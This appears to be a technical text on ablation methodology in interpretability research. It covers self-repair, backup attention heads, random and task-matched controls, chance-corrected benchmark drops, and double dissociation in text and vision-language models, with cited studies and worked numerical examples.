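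For each layer they compared two quantities. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when later layers are free to respond to the ablation. The two are related by

$$\text{total loss} = \text{direct loss} - \text{compensation}$$

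For most layers, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of input. Later layers compensated for some of the damage. Part of this compensation came from an attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but now lowered it less.

At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose a layer adds 5 units to the correct answer's logit. Ablating it removes those 5 units, but later layers restore 3.5, so the logit falls by only 1.5. If the correct answer led the runner-up by 2 units, and the runner-up's logit stayed the same, the model would still give the correct answer. Partial repair can therefore eliminate a benchmark drop.

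McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This ruled out dropout as a general explanation for self-repair, which some researchers had suspected it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found incomplete self-repair after the ablation of single attention heads, in models of several families and sizes.

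### Dormant backups or constant counterweights

The best-studied case is GPT-2-small completing sentences about Mary and John at the store with the right name. Three attention heads copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

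Researchers disagree about what such backups do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many later components constantly counteract an earlier one, and that ablating the earlier one reduces this opposition rather than switching anything on. A finding from *Copy Suppression* (2023) fits this second account well. Two heads that lower the probability of words the model is already about to produce accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the same task.

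To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues studied how four text models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. If a unit switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

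$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $o$ is what the unit contributes regardless of the signal, and $\gamma$ is the slope of its response to the signal. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights.

A counterweight can also look dormant under this formula. If $o = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, and 1 when an ablation brings $\lambda$ to 0. An ordinary ablation compares only two values of $\lambda$, so it can't distinguish this unit from one that switches on after the ablation.

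The straight lines are good evidence for counterweights on this task, but the study covers only true-or-false verdicts and units selected because their output favours or suppresses words related to truth. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten heads tested fitted the pattern. Under both accounts, the drop after ablation understates what the component was contributing.

### Compensation in models that see

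*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found an OR-like relationship between the two halves of a vision-language model. The researchers tested whether LLaVA-1.5-13B's internal states identified parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. The model normally uses the rest of the cat to recognize the ear. The researchers blocked attention from the part's patches to the rest of the picture, then projected the patches' states onto the model's output vocabulary and checked how highly the right word ranked.

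Blocking this attention in the decoder alone made little difference. Blocking it in the encoder alone did more harm at first, but the decoder recovered most of the loss. Blocking it in both made many parts hard to identify. When Takishita and colleagues blocked only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the final result was almost the same as in the intact model. An ablation study of those six layers might have concluded that they add nothing to the recognition of parts. But the right word now rose in the ranking at later decoder layers than usual, which suggests that the decoder was doing work the encoder normally does. Smaller models recovered less. (The study measured how readable the internal states were, so the effect on benchmark answers could differ.)

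In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a picture and blocked one attention head at a time from passing on image information. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit.

That result alone doesn't demonstrate redundancy, because fifty heads that each contribute 2% would produce it too. Kim and colleagues found stronger evidence by counting how many heads they had to keep to preserve 80% of the logit, and how many they had to remove to bring it below 20%. They had to remove considerably more heads than they had to keep, and the gap widened in larger models. If contributions simply added up, the same heads would suffice for both, since removing heads worth 80% leaves 20%. Other heads must therefore have been able to compensate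 for the loss of the most important ones.

### Ablating components together

The direct fix is to ablate suspected duplicates together, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Testing every pair on 400 questions would take about 210 million runs and would still miss any group of three heads that can replace one another.

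Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by ablating a random 75% of the heads, 10,000 times for each picture, and fitting a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads were intact. In the invented example, suppose the researcher ablates each head with probability $p$. The average score is 1 when head 1 is intact. When head 1 is ablated, the score is 1 only if head 2 is intact, so it averages $1 - p$. The estimated contribution of head 1 is the difference, $p$, which is 0.75 if the researcher ablates heads with probability 0.75 but only 0.125 if the probability is 0.125. Ablating heads one at a time corresponds to a $p$ close to zero, which is why the score doesn't drop.

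The method took 0.81 GPU hours per picture, or about 160 GPU hours for 200 pictures. It also measures what a head contributes when most other heads are missing, which may differ from its role in the intact model.

Stepwise ablation requires far fewer runs if the researcher already knows some of the important heads. Gong and colleagues remove a known set $S$ and then ablate each remaining head $u$ in turn, looking for heads whose effect has grown:

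$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

With three known heads in a model of 1,024, stepwise ablation takes 2,044 passes through the test items, or about 818,000 runs for 400 questions. In GPT-2-small, ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by which are active together scored 93%, but ablating the heads it chose matched the effect of ablating the documented backups less closely. Stepwise ablation also depends on starting with the right set. When Gong and colleagues removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the score for growth fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. On other mechanisms, growth correlated only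 weakly with how much a head repaired (0.12 on average).

A simpler joint ablation removes more and more heads from a ranked list. In Shanbhag and colleagues' experiment on PaliGemma, ablating five or ten heads made captions worse, and ablating fifty made them worse still. Performance can fall faster as the group grows because the heads are redundant, or because damage builds up until the model can no longer write a good caption. Joint ablations therefore need random control groups of the same size.

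Joint ablation can also strengthen a negative result. Suharitdamrong and colleagues, for instance, saw no loss of accuracy when they blocked every text token's attention to video and audio in all the late layers at once, so duplicates among the late heads cannot explain that result.

### Measuring the effect before later layers respond

A researcher can also prevent self-repair by holding later components at the values they had in the intact run. This takes almost no extra computation for a component that writes straight to the output. Contributions to the residual stream are additive, so if the researcher also holds the final rescaling constant, one intact run is enough to calculate every component's direct effect on the logit.

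Measuring direct effects misses components that work through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though their direct effects were almost zero. In a vision-language model, if a head passes image information to a word of the question, where a later head uses it, the first head's direct effect would be zero.

Freezing only the suspected backups avoids this problem. After removing the three name-copying heads, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, about twice the 0.28 lost at first. This shows that the backups had been making up for the ablation. The method requires the researcher to know which components to freeze.

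### Keeping only the component

A keep-only test ablates everything except the component or group in question and measures how much of the score remains. In the OR example, keeping only head 1 preserves the full score, and so does keeping only head 2. But removing most of a model is a drastic intervention, and heads that have little to do with the task can also appear to pass.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, ran both keep-only and removal tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a text model that classified the sentiment of sentences. They compared a group of selected heads, about 63 of 512, with equally many random heads from outside the group:

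| Language | Heads | Accuracy kept when only these heads remain | Accuracy lost when these heads are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | Selected | 81% | 53% |
| Indonesian | Random | 43% | 14% |
| Buginese | Selected | 103% | 17% |
| Buginese | Random | 88% | 2% |

On Buginese, keeping only randomly chosen heads preserved 88% of the intact model's accuracy, although removing those heads barely lowered it. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that redundancy or self-repair explains this. Guessing could also contribute. A model that gets 50% right on questions with three equally common answers would keep two-thirds of its accuracy if ablation reduced it to guessing. A keep-only result should therefore be compared with both a random control and the score expected from chance.

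Researchers can also test whether a component is sufficient by transplanting its activity into a model that performs worse. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) identified small groups of attention heads that compare two images, then fine-tuned whole models to match points between pictures. Inserting only those heads' attention patterns from a fine-tuned model into the original recovered 21% to 51% of the improvement. The rest depended on changes elsewhere in the model.

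## Separating loss of a modality from general damage

Large drops need to be interpreted as carefully as small ones, because an image benchmark also tests language, instruction following and answer format. An ablation that disrupts any of these lowers the score, even if the model processes images as well as before.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) collected many examples of such disruption in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed weights in five small text models and had another language model check 112,426 of the resulting outputs for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, one damaged model kept repeating "The boy is pushing the girl", another wrote a few sensible sentences and then refused the request, and a third repeated only the word "the". Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the outputs and off-topic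 text in 39.4%. An image benchmark would mark most such answers wrong, and its score alone would not distinguish this damage from a loss of vision.

### Four units that LLaVA-1.5 cannot do without

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made LLaVA-1.5-7B fail by silencing only four units in one part of its language model. They showed the model pictures of ten kinds of object with the prompt "Describe the object in this image", ranked its units by activation size, and silenced them from the largest down until the model failed. The same four units were enough for every kind of object. Two are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of the language model's 32 layers, counting from 0.

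These four belong to the down-projection, the last step of a feed-forward block. Each is one entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, not an MLP neuron in the sense used so far. When Lu and colleagues silenced hidden units instead, they needed to silence five to cause the collapse, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30.

After the collapse, the model wrote nothing or repeated meaningless characters, even when the input was pure text. Silencing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Tests on images alone would therefore have seemed to support calling these units "image neurons", because they had been selected on images and silencing them caused an enormous drop on new images, while silencing random units did not.

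The researchers also silenced units in the parts of the model that handle vision. The table gives their results for pictures of cars. The CLIP score is a separate model's rating of how well a description fits its picture, and Lu and colleagues treat any score below 22 as no better than that of a random description. Perplexity is low when a model assigns text high probability, and it rises sharply when the model can no longer predict ordinary language.

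| Part of LLaVA-1.5 | Units silenced | CLIP score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.80 | 2.26 |
| Language model (down-projection) | 4 | 20.41 | 15,300 |
| Adapter | 4,000 of 4,096 | 19.65 | 4.52 |
| Vision encoder | 18,500 of 98,304 | 19.21 | 4.14 |

Perplexity shows that one of the three ablations destroyed the model's language ability while the other two left it mostly intact, a difference that can't be seen from the CLIP scores alone.

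Perplexity can miss milder damage, though. As the researchers silenced the hidden units one by one, the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 before they reached the fifth unit, while perplexity stayed stable. Damaging the vision encoder produces the same pattern, but here the outputs already contained stray strings such as "archivi". Lu and colleagues note that a low CLIP score with stable perplexity can mean that the model has lost either its vision or its ability to write coherently. Reading the outputs distinguishes the two, since a model that has lost only its vision should still write fluent sentences, but about the wrong thing.

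### Unreadable answers

The easiest control is to count the answers that the scoring program could not interpret. The invented team's ablation lowered the score on 400 picture questions from 75% to 63%. Suppose the intact model gave 4 unreadable answers and the ablated model gave 60.

| | Correct | Wrong but readable | Unreadable | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 300 | 96 | 4 | 75.8% |
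| Ablated | 252 | 88 | 60 | 74.1% |

Among the readable answers, accuracy hardly changed. The last column can mislead, because the model may have stopped following the answer format mainly on the hard questions. But if it would have answered 48 of the 60 questions with unreadable answers correctly, formatting failures account for the entire 12-point drop. The team could check this by scoring the probability the model gives each option, as Kadir and Sonntag did.

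A score far below chance, like the zeros that MINER's masks produced on MMLU, is a warning sign even without such a count. A damaged model can also give readable answers that mean nothing, for example by always choosing "A", so it helps to count how often the model picks each option.

Some breakdowns depend on how each word is selected from the model's predictions. Roll and colleagues normally selected the most probable next word, which encourages repetitive loops. For one kind of lesion in a Gemma model, the loops disappeared when they sampled words with some randomness and penalized repetition. If a benchmark drop disappears under such a change, the ablation probably did not remove the model's ability to see.

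### Fluency and text-only tasks

A count of unreadable answers can't detect a model that keeps to the format but reasons badly or no longer understands the question. Detecting that damage requires tests without images, such as perplexity on ordinary prose that has nothing to do with pictures. A model that can't see a car in an image will give a lower probability to a description of it, which may be why perplexity in the table doubled when the researchers damaged the vision encoder.

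*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why ablation studies need to check for general damage. Cui and colleagues looked for weights that six text models need for English, Chinese and French alike, and zeroed the top 1%. They then used the models' internal states to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to a story, and the predictions became 60% less accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same lesion raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that damaged would probably be worse at predicting anything that depends on language, so the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the zeroed weights carry whatever the models share with the brain. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general corruption could explain part of their result.

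Zeroing weights important for only one language left the models working but weakened predictions, most of all for native speakers of that language. This smaller effect is better evidence of a specific loss, because it can't be the result of a broken model.

Perplexity on prose is a weak test of general damage by itself, since the model could still write well but fail to follow instructions. A better text task has the same answer format as the image benchmark and requires similar reasoning. The image benchmark can serve as that task if the team also runs the ablated model without the images, provided that the model's score without images was high enough before ablation for a drop to show.

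### Random components

A matched random control can overturn a finding. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) trained small text models on English and one of 15 other languages, then looked for the units that handle English grammar. Following earlier research, the researchers first zeroed selected units in the output of each layer. This made the models worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but zeroing random units of the same kind did practically the same harm. When they instead zeroed individual neurons inside the attention and feed-forward blocks, accuracy fell by up to about 3% for the selected neurons and less than 1% for random ones.

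Without the control, both experiments would have looked like successes. Issam and colleagues interpret the first result as a sign that the units may be so broad that removing any of them damages the model generally.

But the four units in LLaVA-1.5 would easily pass the random control. Most units in a large model matter little, so a random draw will usually miss the few that matter for all input. The control therefore can't distinguish those units from ones that matter only for images.

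### Random components shifted by the same amount

The usual random control has another weakness. Replacing activations with an average may change the selected neurons' activations a lot and the random neurons' activations hardly at all, in which case the control compares a strong disturbance with a weak one.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a control for general damage. The study selected neurons whose activations in one language differ clearly from those in six others, and replaced their activations with the average for the other languages. Suppose a selected neuron averages 5 on English text, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3 on the other languages. Replacing 5 with 3 moves it by two standard deviations. A random neuron might average 0.40 on English and 0.39 on the other languages, with a standard deviation of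 0.05, so the same replacement would move it by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

The stricter control gives each random neuron $i$ the same normalized shift as the selected neuron $s$ it is paired with:

$$\tilde a_i = \mu_i + z\,\sigma_i, \qquad z = \frac{r_s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of a neuron's activation, and $r_s$ is the value that replaces the selected neuron's activation. In the example, $z$ is −2, so the random neuron's activation goes from 0.40 to 0.30.

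In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the neurons selected for a language lowered the average log-probability of text in that language by 1.198. Shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations lowered it by 0.013, so the size of the shift in standard deviations does not explain the damage.

The control does not equalize the absolute change in a neuron's activation, which determines its effect on the residual stream. In the example, this change is 2 for the selected neuron and 0.1 for the random one, so the selected neurons may have had more influence over the rest of the model. The result on other languages is evidence against general damage, since changing the selected neurons did less harm there (0.006) than changing the random ones (0.013).

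The same study measured the effect of intervening on the neurons with a reading test that has the same multiple-choice questions in every language. Accuracy fell by 4.94 points in the language associated with the neurons and did not fall on average in the others. If the intervention had damaged the model's general ability to answer in the multiple-choice format, scores should have fallen in every language.

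### Components chosen for another task

A more demanding control ablates components that matter for something else, instead of random ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used it to test circuits, which are small sets of components identified as jointly responsible for a behaviour. The study covers only text models, but its method applies just as well to modalities.

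They chose six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, picking an object's colour from a short passage, and answering easy and hard school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B. For each model and task, the procedure was as follows:

1. Score every component on each of 1,000 examples with an attribution method, and keep the top 10% for each example.
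2. Put a component in the task's circuit if it is on the list for at least half of the examples.
3. Set the whole circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.

The study used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG estimates each component's effect from gradients at several points between the original input and an altered one, so it depends less on any single gradient than attribution patching does. RelP uses relevance propagation, the technique behind CRANE. The study also built circuits from two kinds of components: attention heads together with whole MLP blocks, and individual MLP neurons.

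Their measure of necessity subtracts the damage done by a random control of the same size and mix of types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{accuracy}(\text{intact})}$$

If the invented team's model scores 75% intact, 73% without twenty random heads and 63% without the selected ones, necessity is 10/75, or 0.13.

The specificity gap compares the circuit with those of the other tasks. For task $A$ with circuit $S_A$, among a set of tasks $T$,

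$$G_A = D(S_A, A) - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A} D(S_B, A)$$

where $D$ is the benchmark drop. Suppose the image heads lower the image score by 12 points, heads chosen for audio lower it by 9, and heads chosen for text lower it by 11. The gap is 12 − 10 = 2 points, so the "image heads" are barely worse to lose than the others. Every drop in this formula comes from the same benchmark, so a benchmark that is easily upset by any damage can't create a gap by that fact alone.

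The table gives the first two measures, averaged over models and tasks. The last column shows how much of a typical example's own top 10% also belonged to the task's circuit.

| Parts of the circuit | Attribution method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Recurring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
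| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Ablating the circuits in the top row lowered accuracy more than ablating random components did, and the difference was more than half of the intact model's accuracy. That comparison is the usual standard for identifying the parts of a model responsible for a task. However, ablating a different task's circuit did almost exactly the same harm. A comparison with random components can show that a circuit is important, but to find out whether it is selective, a researcher has to compare it with components that are important for something else.

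The results held up when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

### Why the larger circuits were so unspecific

Circuit size explains much of the top row. The published sizes imply that, in Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition had about 57 components, including all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on almost any task, so a gap close to zero is expected. Too few blocks also remained outside these circuits to form a random control of the same type, so their necessity figures can't come from a fully matched comparison.

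The finding is therefore weaker evidence about attention heads than it appears from the table. The gap was about 13 points in the Gemma models, where RelP selected more heads, and close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models. Judging heads by themselves would require repeating the test with circuits made only of heads.

The components that one task's circuit did not share with another's were generally not specific to that task. Li and Subramani ablated these unshared components separately. For five of the six tasks, ablating a task's unshared components hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

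Neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but not exclusive to them. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the EAP-IG neurons for the colour task or either set of science questions removed 55–72% of the model's accuracy on that task. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26–31%.

Most of the neurons that seemed to matter also differed from one example to the next. On a typical example, only about 4% of the highest-scoring neurons belonged to the task's circuit. On the name task, ablating the recurring neurons did not lower accuracy.

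A further experiment with Gemma 2 2B suggests why. The researchers removed features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the model's states. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples of the name task left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that identify the name vary from sentence to sentence. By the same logic, neurons that are active for most pictures in a benchmark might respond to its standard prompt rather than to the pictures.

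The two attribution methods also produced different circuits for the same task. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the overlap was only 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 50-component circuits with that overlap would share about 19 components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

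### Picking a fair rival

For a multimodal model, researchers would choose image heads and audio heads by the same rule and in equal numbers, then ablate each set separately and measure performance on the image benchmark.

The audio heads have to matter for audio, so ablating them should lower the score on an audio benchmark. If the selection rule works badly on recordings, it may return heads that do nothing, and the comparison is then another random control. The full crossed comparison, called a double dissociation, builds on the drop in the audio score.

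The two benchmarks should also require the same kind of answer. With RelP, circuits for the colour task and the science questions, which are all multiple choice, overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. If the image benchmark requires a letter and the audio benchmark requires a transcript, ablating heads that help the model reply with a letter would lower only the image score, and those heads would look like image heads.

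### Ablations with the same overall damage

Two sets of equal size can still do very different amounts of general damage. Cui and colleagues recommend a control that holds the overall loss of language ability constant and changes which parameters the researcher removes. In practice, this means enlarging the control set until it does as much general harm as the selected set. These are invented results, with each drop in points:

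| Heads ablated | Selected: image drop | Selected: text drop | Random: image drop | Random: text drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 25 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 50 | 40 | 14 | 8 |

Ablating the forty selected heads lowers the image score by 20 points more than ablating forty random heads, but it also lowers the text score three times as much. Ablating eighty random heads is a closer match, since it lowers the text score by 8 points, compared with 9 for the selected heads. It lowers the image score by 14 points, compared with 25 for the selected heads, so about 11 of those 25 points go beyond what general damage of this size would explain.

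The team has to match the sets on a measure that doesn't involve images. If it matched them on how much the model's answers to picture questions changed, it would count the loss of vision as general damage and subtract the effect it was looking for.

Roll and colleagues paired each feed-forward lesion in two text models with an attention lesion in the same layer that changed the model's next-word probabilities and final internal state by about the same amount. The typical pair still differed by 27 percentage points in its pattern of symptoms, which suggests that the type of component affects how a model fails, not only how badly. However, each pattern comes from just 20 prompts, so two equally strong attention lesions would also differ somewhat. One would have to subtract that difference before attributing the 27 points to the type of component. The researchers say they have yet to fully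 match lesions across all their models and outputs.

### Graded doses

Whether an ablation looks selective can depend on how many heads it removes. In the invented table, the model loses 12 points on images and 1 on text when twenty selected heads are ablated, which looks highly selective. When eighty heads are ablated in the same order, it loses 50 points on images and 40 on text, which looks like general collapse. A paper that reported only one of these rows could support either conclusion, depending on which row it reported.

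Real models can fail just as abruptly. With pictures of cars, InstructBLIP, the other model Lu and colleagues tested, showed only a modest rise in perplexity until they had silenced 1,100 hidden units, and it collapsed at 1,200. Li and Subramani found a more gradual loss of selectivity. When they built circuits from the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP.

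An ablation that is too small can miss an effect. Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they zeroed a quarter of one set of feed-forward weights in several layers at once, 41% of the outputs contained repetition loops, compared with 2% after a similar lesion to attention.

The most useful pattern is a wide range of doses over which the image score falls and the text score holds steady, similar to what Lin and colleagues found for emotion recognition and unrelated audio tasks. Even then, the image benchmark may just be more sensitive to any ablation. In the invented table, random ablation also lowers the image score sooner than the text score, so the curve for the selected heads means little until the team plots it beside the curve for random heads, and preferably the one for audio heads too.

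## Comparing drops between benchmarks

An ablation that harms two abilities equally can still lower their benchmark scores by different amounts. The benchmarks may differ in how often a guess is right, how close the intact model is to a perfect score, how hard the questions are and how the scoring works, and any one of these differences can produce a gap. For example, suppose that ablating a set of heads lowers a model's score by 20 points on an image benchmark and by 5 points on a text benchmark. The heads may be equally important for both abilities, even though the drop on the image benchmark is four times as large.

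### Equal damage, unequal drops

Test designers often use a curve to describe how accuracy depends on ability. For questions with four options, the curve is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + 0.75 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the questions, measured on the same scale. The 0.25 is the success rate of pure guessing. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the effect of losing one unit of ability depends on where the model starts:

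| Ability minus difficulty in the intact model | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy after losing one unit (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4 | 91.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 79.8 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 62.5 | 45.2 | 17.3 |
| −2 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 5.4 |

If the starting gap is 0 on the image benchmark and 3 on the text benchmark, the same damage lowers the score by 17.3 points on images and 5.4 on text. The text questions are so easy for the intact model that it can lose a unit of ability and still answer most of them. Scores also drop little on a very hard benchmark, because the intact model was mostly guessing.

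### Raw, relative and chance-corrected drops

Besides the raw drop, $s - s'$, and the relative drop, $(s - s')/s$, researchers can calculate a chance-corrected drop:

$$\text{chance-corrected drop} = \frac{s - s'}{s - g}$$

Here $s$ is the intact score, $s'$ the ablated score and $g$ the score expected from guessing.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, and an ablation halves the share that it knows. The format of the answers then determines the raw drop:

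| Format | Intact (%) | Ablated (%) | Raw drop (points) | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Four options | 70 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 32% | 50% |
| Yes or no | 80 | 65 | 15 | 19% | 50% |

Only the chance-corrected drop shows that, in each case, the model lost the ability to answer half of the questions it could previously answer without guessing. Chance correction accounts for guessing but not for difficulty. It makes the comparison more misleading for the two benchmarks with starting gaps of 0 and 3. Their raw drops differ by a factor of about three, their relative drops (28% and 5.6%) by five, and their chance-corrected drops (46% and 7.5%) by six.

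One can also undo the curve by converting the share of answers known, $c = (s - g)/(1 - g)$, to log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. In the example, the log-odds fall by exactly 1 on both benchmarks. But this works only if the curve is right and every question on a benchmark is equally hard. Log-odds are also unstable near a perfect score. On 400 four-option questions, a model with two errors has log-odds 0.7 higher than a model with four, which is most of the loss of 1 above.

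The guessing score rests on the assumption that a model guesses independently on each question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used pairs of questions with opposite answers and gave credit only when a model got both right, so independent guessing would earn 25%. It reports that the small model GPT-2 scored 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning, because it tended to prefer the same answer to both questions. Correcting for chance would make these scores negative, which makes no sense as a measure of knowledge. For an image benchmark, the text-only floor is usually a better baseline than the guessing score.

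Scoring questions in pairs also changes the size of a drop. If an ablation lowers accuracy on single questions by 10 points, from 90% to 80%, and errors occur independently, the share of pairs with both answers correct falls by 17 points, from 81% to 64%. Transcription scores and caption ratings are even harder to compare with accuracy, because a point on one scale doesn't equal a fixed number of points on the other.

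The simplest remedy is to choose benchmarks with the same format, the same scoring and similar intact scores. If that is impossible, a team can report all three kinds of drop and check whether they agree. Even if they all agree, the benchmarks may still differ in difficulty, as in the example with starting gaps of 0 and 3.

### Why a second set of components helps

Neuropsychologists met the same problem in people with brain damage. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Hans-Lukas Teuber considered evidence in 1955 that damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if patients could still tell things apart by touch, sight might simply be more vulnerable to damage there. Teuber wanted evidence that damage at another site could impair touch and spare sight. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

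Suppose that ablating set A in a multimodal model lowers the image score by 20 points and the text score by 5, while ablating set B lowers the image score by 4 and the text score by 18. If the first result arose only because the image benchmark is more fragile, ablating set B should also have lowered the image score more than the text score.

However, it is not enough for the larger drop to switch from one benchmark to the other. Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that different amounts of damage to a single system can produce such a switch, which he called a resource artefact. The curve from the start of this section gives an example. The image benchmark again has a starting gap of 0 and the text benchmark a gap of 3:

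| Ablation | Image drop (points) | Text drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (one unit of ability) | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| Strong (four units) | 36.2 | 51.3 |

The weak ablation lowers the image score more than the text score, and the strong ablation does the opposite. The image score falls first because the image questions are harder, but it soon approaches the guessing score and cannot fall much further. The text score starts higher, so it can fall by more points. A team might present this as a double dissociation, although both ablations reduced the same general ability.

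Comparing the ablations on each benchmark separately reveals the artefact, because the strong ablation did more harm on both. In a true crossover, ablating set A lowers the image score more than ablating set B does, while ablating set B lowers the text score more. A single general ability can't explain a crossover if both scores rise with that ability, because the ablation that left the model with less of it would lower both scores more.

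Differences in guessing, difficulty and scoring can't explain a crossover either, because each comparison is within one benchmark. Rescaling the image scores might change the size of the difference between A and B, but not which did more harm. The specificity gap depends on the same comparison. But interpreting drops of 20 and 5 from a single set always requires a comparison across benchmarks.

### What the critics objected to

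A crossover rules out a single general ability, but it does not establish that the model has separate systems for images and text. Shallice listed other explanations. In one example that Davies quotes, one patient can see at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and another can see at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, yet both locations belong to one continuous map. Similarly, ablating the heads that read the left half of a picture, and separately those that read the right half, could produce a double dissociation between two benchmarks whose answers lie on different sides.

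David Plaut gave the best-known counterexample in 1995, in an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Every word went through a direct pathway, which produced a first estimate of its meaning, and a clean-up pathway, which refined that estimate. Removing 20% of the connections in the direct pathway mainly impaired the reading of abstract words such as "truth", whereas removing 70% of those in the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete words such as "table". The network had no separate part for either kind of word. Concrete words benefited more from the clean-up because they had more features of meaning.

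Image and text tasks could likewise share two sets of heads but depend on them to different degrees. Ablating each set separately would then produce a crossover even though both sets served both modalities. Plaut also warned that random lesions of equal size in the same network can have different effects. An experimenter who tried enough lesions could pick one that hurt image tasks more and another that hurt text tasks more.

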